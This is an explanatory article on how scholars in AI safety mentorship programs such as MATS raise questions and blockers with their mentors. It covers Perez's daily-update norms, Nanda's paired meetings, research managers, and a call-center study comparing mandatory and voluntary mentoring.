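The scholar's own messages contain more reliable signs. The part about what the scholar has tried is usually empty or lists only an AI assistant's suggestions. Another sign is that the mentor keeps replying with links to documentation or with an answer from two weeks ago. The scholar may also apply each fix without being able to explain why it worked, which is a bad sign because the same question will soon come back in another form.

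A scholar who recognises these signs should change how they ask before asking for less help. Writing down a guess and testing it before each message will answer many of their questions. They can combine several small questions into one message and save any that aren't holding up work for the next check-in, but they should raise doubts about the experiment itself right away.

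## How mentorship programs make asking routine

A scholar can save small questions for the next check-in only if one is coming soon. Scholars may also hold back questions out of embarrassment, and MATS has found that mentors' role in judging who continues after the main program can discourage scholars from telling them about problems. Mentors rarely have time to look for those problems themselves. In a survey of the winter 2023–24 cohort, 95% of mentors said that supervising one more scholar would take time from their own projects.

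Programs and mentors set regular times for scholars to report blockers, so scholars don't have to decide each time whether a problem deserves their mentor's attention.

### Perez's project norms

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez sets out default norms for the projects he supervises outside Anthropic. He wrote them for junior collaborators, and people with two or more first-author papers in machine learning can work more independently. Each project has its own Slack channel, where the whole team can see everything about it. After every full day of work, the scholar posts a daily update with three parts. For the scholar who wants to stop a model from agreeing with users who are wrong, it might read:

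> Last: I tested the trained model on 300 new opinions. It agreed with 24% of them, down from 58% before training, so the training does work on opinions.
>
> Next: I'll write 500 training chats about false factual claims and start a run tonight.
>
> Blockers: Nothing is stopping me, but I'm not sure if the new chats should cover the same subjects as the test claims. I'll keep them separate unless someone objects.

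Under "Blockers", Perez wants to hear about any fear, uncertainty or doubt, and anything that is slowing the scholar down. The worry in the example might seem too small for its own message, but the update has a place for it. The scholar also has to fill in that part every day, and it is hard to write "none" after being stuck on the same bug for three days.

Perez skims the updates to see whether someone is working on something unnecessary or is more stuck than he expected, but he doesn't promise to answer. He encourages the rest of the team to comment. His Slack replies can be slow, so the next meeting may come before he answers. Scholars can book extra time in his open calendar, and should message him directly about anything urgent or private.

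Some problems, such as a conflict with a teammate, don't belong in a shared channel. Perez asks everyone to book a one-to-one with him every four weeks, "even if there's nothing to discuss", because an open conversation can reveal problems nobody would have put on an agenda. He also suggests that people working full-time on a project meet their other collaborators at least once a week without him. He says that when people tell him too little, he spends a lot of effort guessing whether they are happy and where they are stuck, often without success.

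If a daily update takes ten minutes, the fifty updates in a ten-week program take a little over eight hours, or about one working day. Preventing a single wasted day would make up for that time. Perez is willing to make the updates less frequent later in a project, and says it isn't a big problem if someone would rather not post them.

### How Nanda and other MATS mentors arrange it

MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda and working habits. In Nanda's stream, about eight scholars work in pairs, and he meets each pair for 90 minutes a week. This takes him about six hours, half the time he would need to meet each scholar separately for 90 minutes. Pairing also gives each scholar a colleague who knows the project and is usually easier to reach than Nanda.

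Before this stage, about 32 candidates spend five weeks in an online exploration phase. Nanda warned them that there was one of him and more than thirty of them, so they have to take most of their questions to each other. Ha (2025) announced the same two phases and numbers of people for the following summer in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, but gave no meeting hours.

Other streams vary considerably in how they handle questions between meetings. The table compares Nanda's 2025 terms with some that MATS advertised for summer and autumn 2026.

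| Stream | Regular meetings | Between meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda (2025) | 90 minutes a week per pair | Some Slack support |
| Anthropic (autumn 2026) | Weekly with mentors; on some projects, also daily with peers | One primary mentor is the default person to ask |
| Shard theory (autumn 2026) | Weekly one-to-one and team lunch | Scholars can get in touch at any time but should mostly figure things out alone |
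| Science of scheming (autumn 2026) | One hour a week | Slack replies typically within a day; extra calls for anyone who is stuck |
| AI and biosecurity (autumn 2026) | 30 minutes every Monday and Thursday | Replies typically within a day; no help with debugging |
| AI control (summer 2026) | One hour a week | Daily updates encouraged; replies typically within two days |
| Arthur Conmy (summer 2026) | One-hour group meeting a week | The mentor often arranges extra meetings to see how scholars are doing |

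The stated reply times help because a scholar who knows that an answer normally takes two days won't read a day's silence as annoyance. Naming a primary mentor also helps on projects with several mentors, where a scholar may otherwise not know whom to ask and each mentor may assume that another has answered.

The biosecurity mentor offers no more meeting time than a mentor who gives one hour a week, but scholars wait less for a meeting. If a problem is equally likely to come up at any point in the working week, the average wait is 2.5 working days with one weekly meeting and 1.3 with meetings on Monday and Thursday. The drawback is that the mentor has to recall the project twice a week instead of once.

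Scholars in the shard theory stream are told that they can get in touch at any time but should mostly manage alone, which could easily confuse them. MATS (2026) likewise lists the ability to work independently "while seeking feedback strategically" among the traits of people who do well in the program. A scholar who gets both messages should ask the mentor in the first week for examples of questions worth an interruption.

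### What a question before Thursday might have saved

The MATS scholar from early 2026 who lost a full day to a doomed experiment was in the shard theory stream. The scholar's week centered on a Thursday meeting, where the scholar and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. The feedback was precise and very valuable, but it came too late to prevent the lost day.

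Asking earlier could have saved at most that day, and only if a mentor had replied in time and could have seen the flaw from a description of the plan. Suppose one experiment in five is doomed, each doomed experiment takes eight hours, and a short message beforehand would prevent a third of them. Writing a ten-minute message before every experiment would take the scholar 50 minutes per doomed experiment and save an average of 2 hours 40 minutes.

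The mentor's time counts too. If each message takes two minutes to read and an hour of the mentor's time is worth five of the scholar's, the total rises to the equivalent of 100 minutes of the scholar's time, which is still less than the messages save. If the mentor's hour is worth twenty of the scholar's, the total rises to 250 minutes, more than the messages save. In that case the scholar should describe most experiments to a teammate and send the mentor only the longest or least certain ones.

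The scholar also advises replying right away when a mentor writes on Slack, because the mentor is probably free at that moment. It helps to have the next question already written.

### Research managers

Until 2023, MATS offered "Scholar Support", one-to-one sessions on planning and productivity that scholars could book. That autumn, it tried having a staff member meet each of Perez's scholars in London every week, whether or not they had a problem. The staff member asked how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, how much computing power they needed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez, and wrote him a weekly report. Perez said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins and wished they had started sooner.

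MATS made this its main form of support in the winter 2023–24 program and called it research management. According to MATS, research managers now meet weekly with most scholars and mentors. The program they support has grown from 63 scholars that winter to 120 in the *Summer 2026* program.

The London research manager who wrote *What I like about MATS and research management* prefers the title "research coach". In this account, scholars and mentors meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only research, although MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour. The research manager helps with everything else, including conflicts, career plans, sleep, and making the most of those 30 minutes.

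A research manager can also raise an issue that a scholar hasn't taken to the mentor. One mentor switched from group meetings to one-to-ones because of feedback relayed by the research manager. Another said small problems came up in the research manager's meetings that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. Scholars may still hold back if they think everything they say will reach the person who evaluates them, so MATS planned for managers to pass on information only with the scholar's consent.

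At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked scholars and mentors what research management had been worth to them. The table shows the median answers.

| | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra productive hours | 10 | 4 |
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Grant they would have accepted instead | $1,000 | $3,000 |

These are rough guesses. Ten percent of a ten-week full-time program is about 40 hours, four times what the median scholar reported gaining. Some of the benefit may have come from choosing better work instead of working more, but people may also be bad at estimating such things. Only about 15 mentors answered, judging by the reported totals and averages, and MATS had no comparison group without research managers.

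In the same survey, more than half of the mentors said that without research managers, they would probably not have spent the extra time with their scholars themselves. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would have stepped in and done the job better. But one experienced scholar who worked alone thought the meetings were mostly a poor use of time, and 40% of mentors who had worked with a research manager suggested that theirs could have more research experience.

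In January 2026, MATS reported that scholars had rated its latest program 9.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.2 in winter 2023–24. These ratings cover the program as a whole, so they don't measure how much the research managers contributed.

If research managers report problems for scholars, scholars may not learn to do it themselves. In an online discussion of the role, one commenter suggested that managers write the reports at first and gradually help scholars write their own, because communicating well with a mentor is among the most important soft skills in research. A research manager agreed that the skill matters but didn't want to spend much of a ten-week program on it, because scholars are already short of time for their projects. The manager proposed a workshop near the end of the program, or practice during the extension, when scholars work more independently.

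The manager who wrote the reports for Perez used to have scholars edit them before Perez saw them. This seems a good compromise, because editing takes only a few minutes and shows scholars how someone else would describe their blockers to a busy mentor. By the extension phase, scholars should write the reports themselves, since few of their later jobs will come with a research manager.

### Offering help or scheduling it

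When MATS replaced bookable sessions with weekly meetings, it assumed that some people who need help won't sign up for it. A field experiment at an American call center supports that assumption. For *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, researchers followed 591 new sales agents, hired in 52 groups in 2019, and randomly chose whether each group's mentoring program would be mandatory or voluntary.

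In the mandatory groups, about half of the agents, chosen at random, got a mentor without being asked whether they wanted one. In the voluntary groups, agents could privately decline, and a random share of those who accepted got a mentor. The mentors were experienced colleagues with no authority over the agents. The firm asked each pair to meet for only 30 minutes a week for four weeks.

In the mandatory groups, agents with a mentor brought in 19% more revenue a day over their first two months than agents without one. About 45% of the benefit lasted through the first six months. In the voluntary groups, mentoring made no difference to the sales of agents who accepted it.

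The researchers estimate that about a third of the difference between the two versions is due to who declined. The 17% who turned the program down earned the firm 23 to 30% less than agents who accepted but were not given a mentor. In the mandatory groups, the agents most like these decliners gained the most from mentoring.

The researchers suspect that much of the rest came from how the firm presented the program. Agents in the mandatory groups were more likely to meet their mentors, and even those who would probably have volunteered gained more than similar agents in the voluntary groups. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. An earlier version of the study, *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2021), found no sign that the presentation mattered and attributed the difference mainly to who declined.

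The researchers didn't ask the agents why they declined. In a separate national survey, Sandvik and colleagues found that workers stayed out of such programs because they doubted the benefits, didn't want to spend the time, or found it socially hard to seek help from coworkers or bosses. The last reason is close to what Nanda wrote about himself.

Call-center work is very different from alignment research. An experienced agent knows how to sell a television package and can explain it in two hours, but an alignment mentor may not know the answer to a scholar's question. MATS also accepted only 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24, so probably few of its scholars struggle as much as the weakest agents did. Everyone at MATS chose to have a mentor by applying, so the experiment is more relevant to help that scholars can still decline once they are there, such as optional coaching or an extra meeting.

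For that kind of help, the safest default for a new scholar is probably a fixed meeting that can be cancelled when there is nothing to discuss. Perez wants a one-to-one every four weeks but leaves the scholar to book it, even though he has noticed that people book too few. A mentor who shares his concern could put the meetings in the calendar on the first day.
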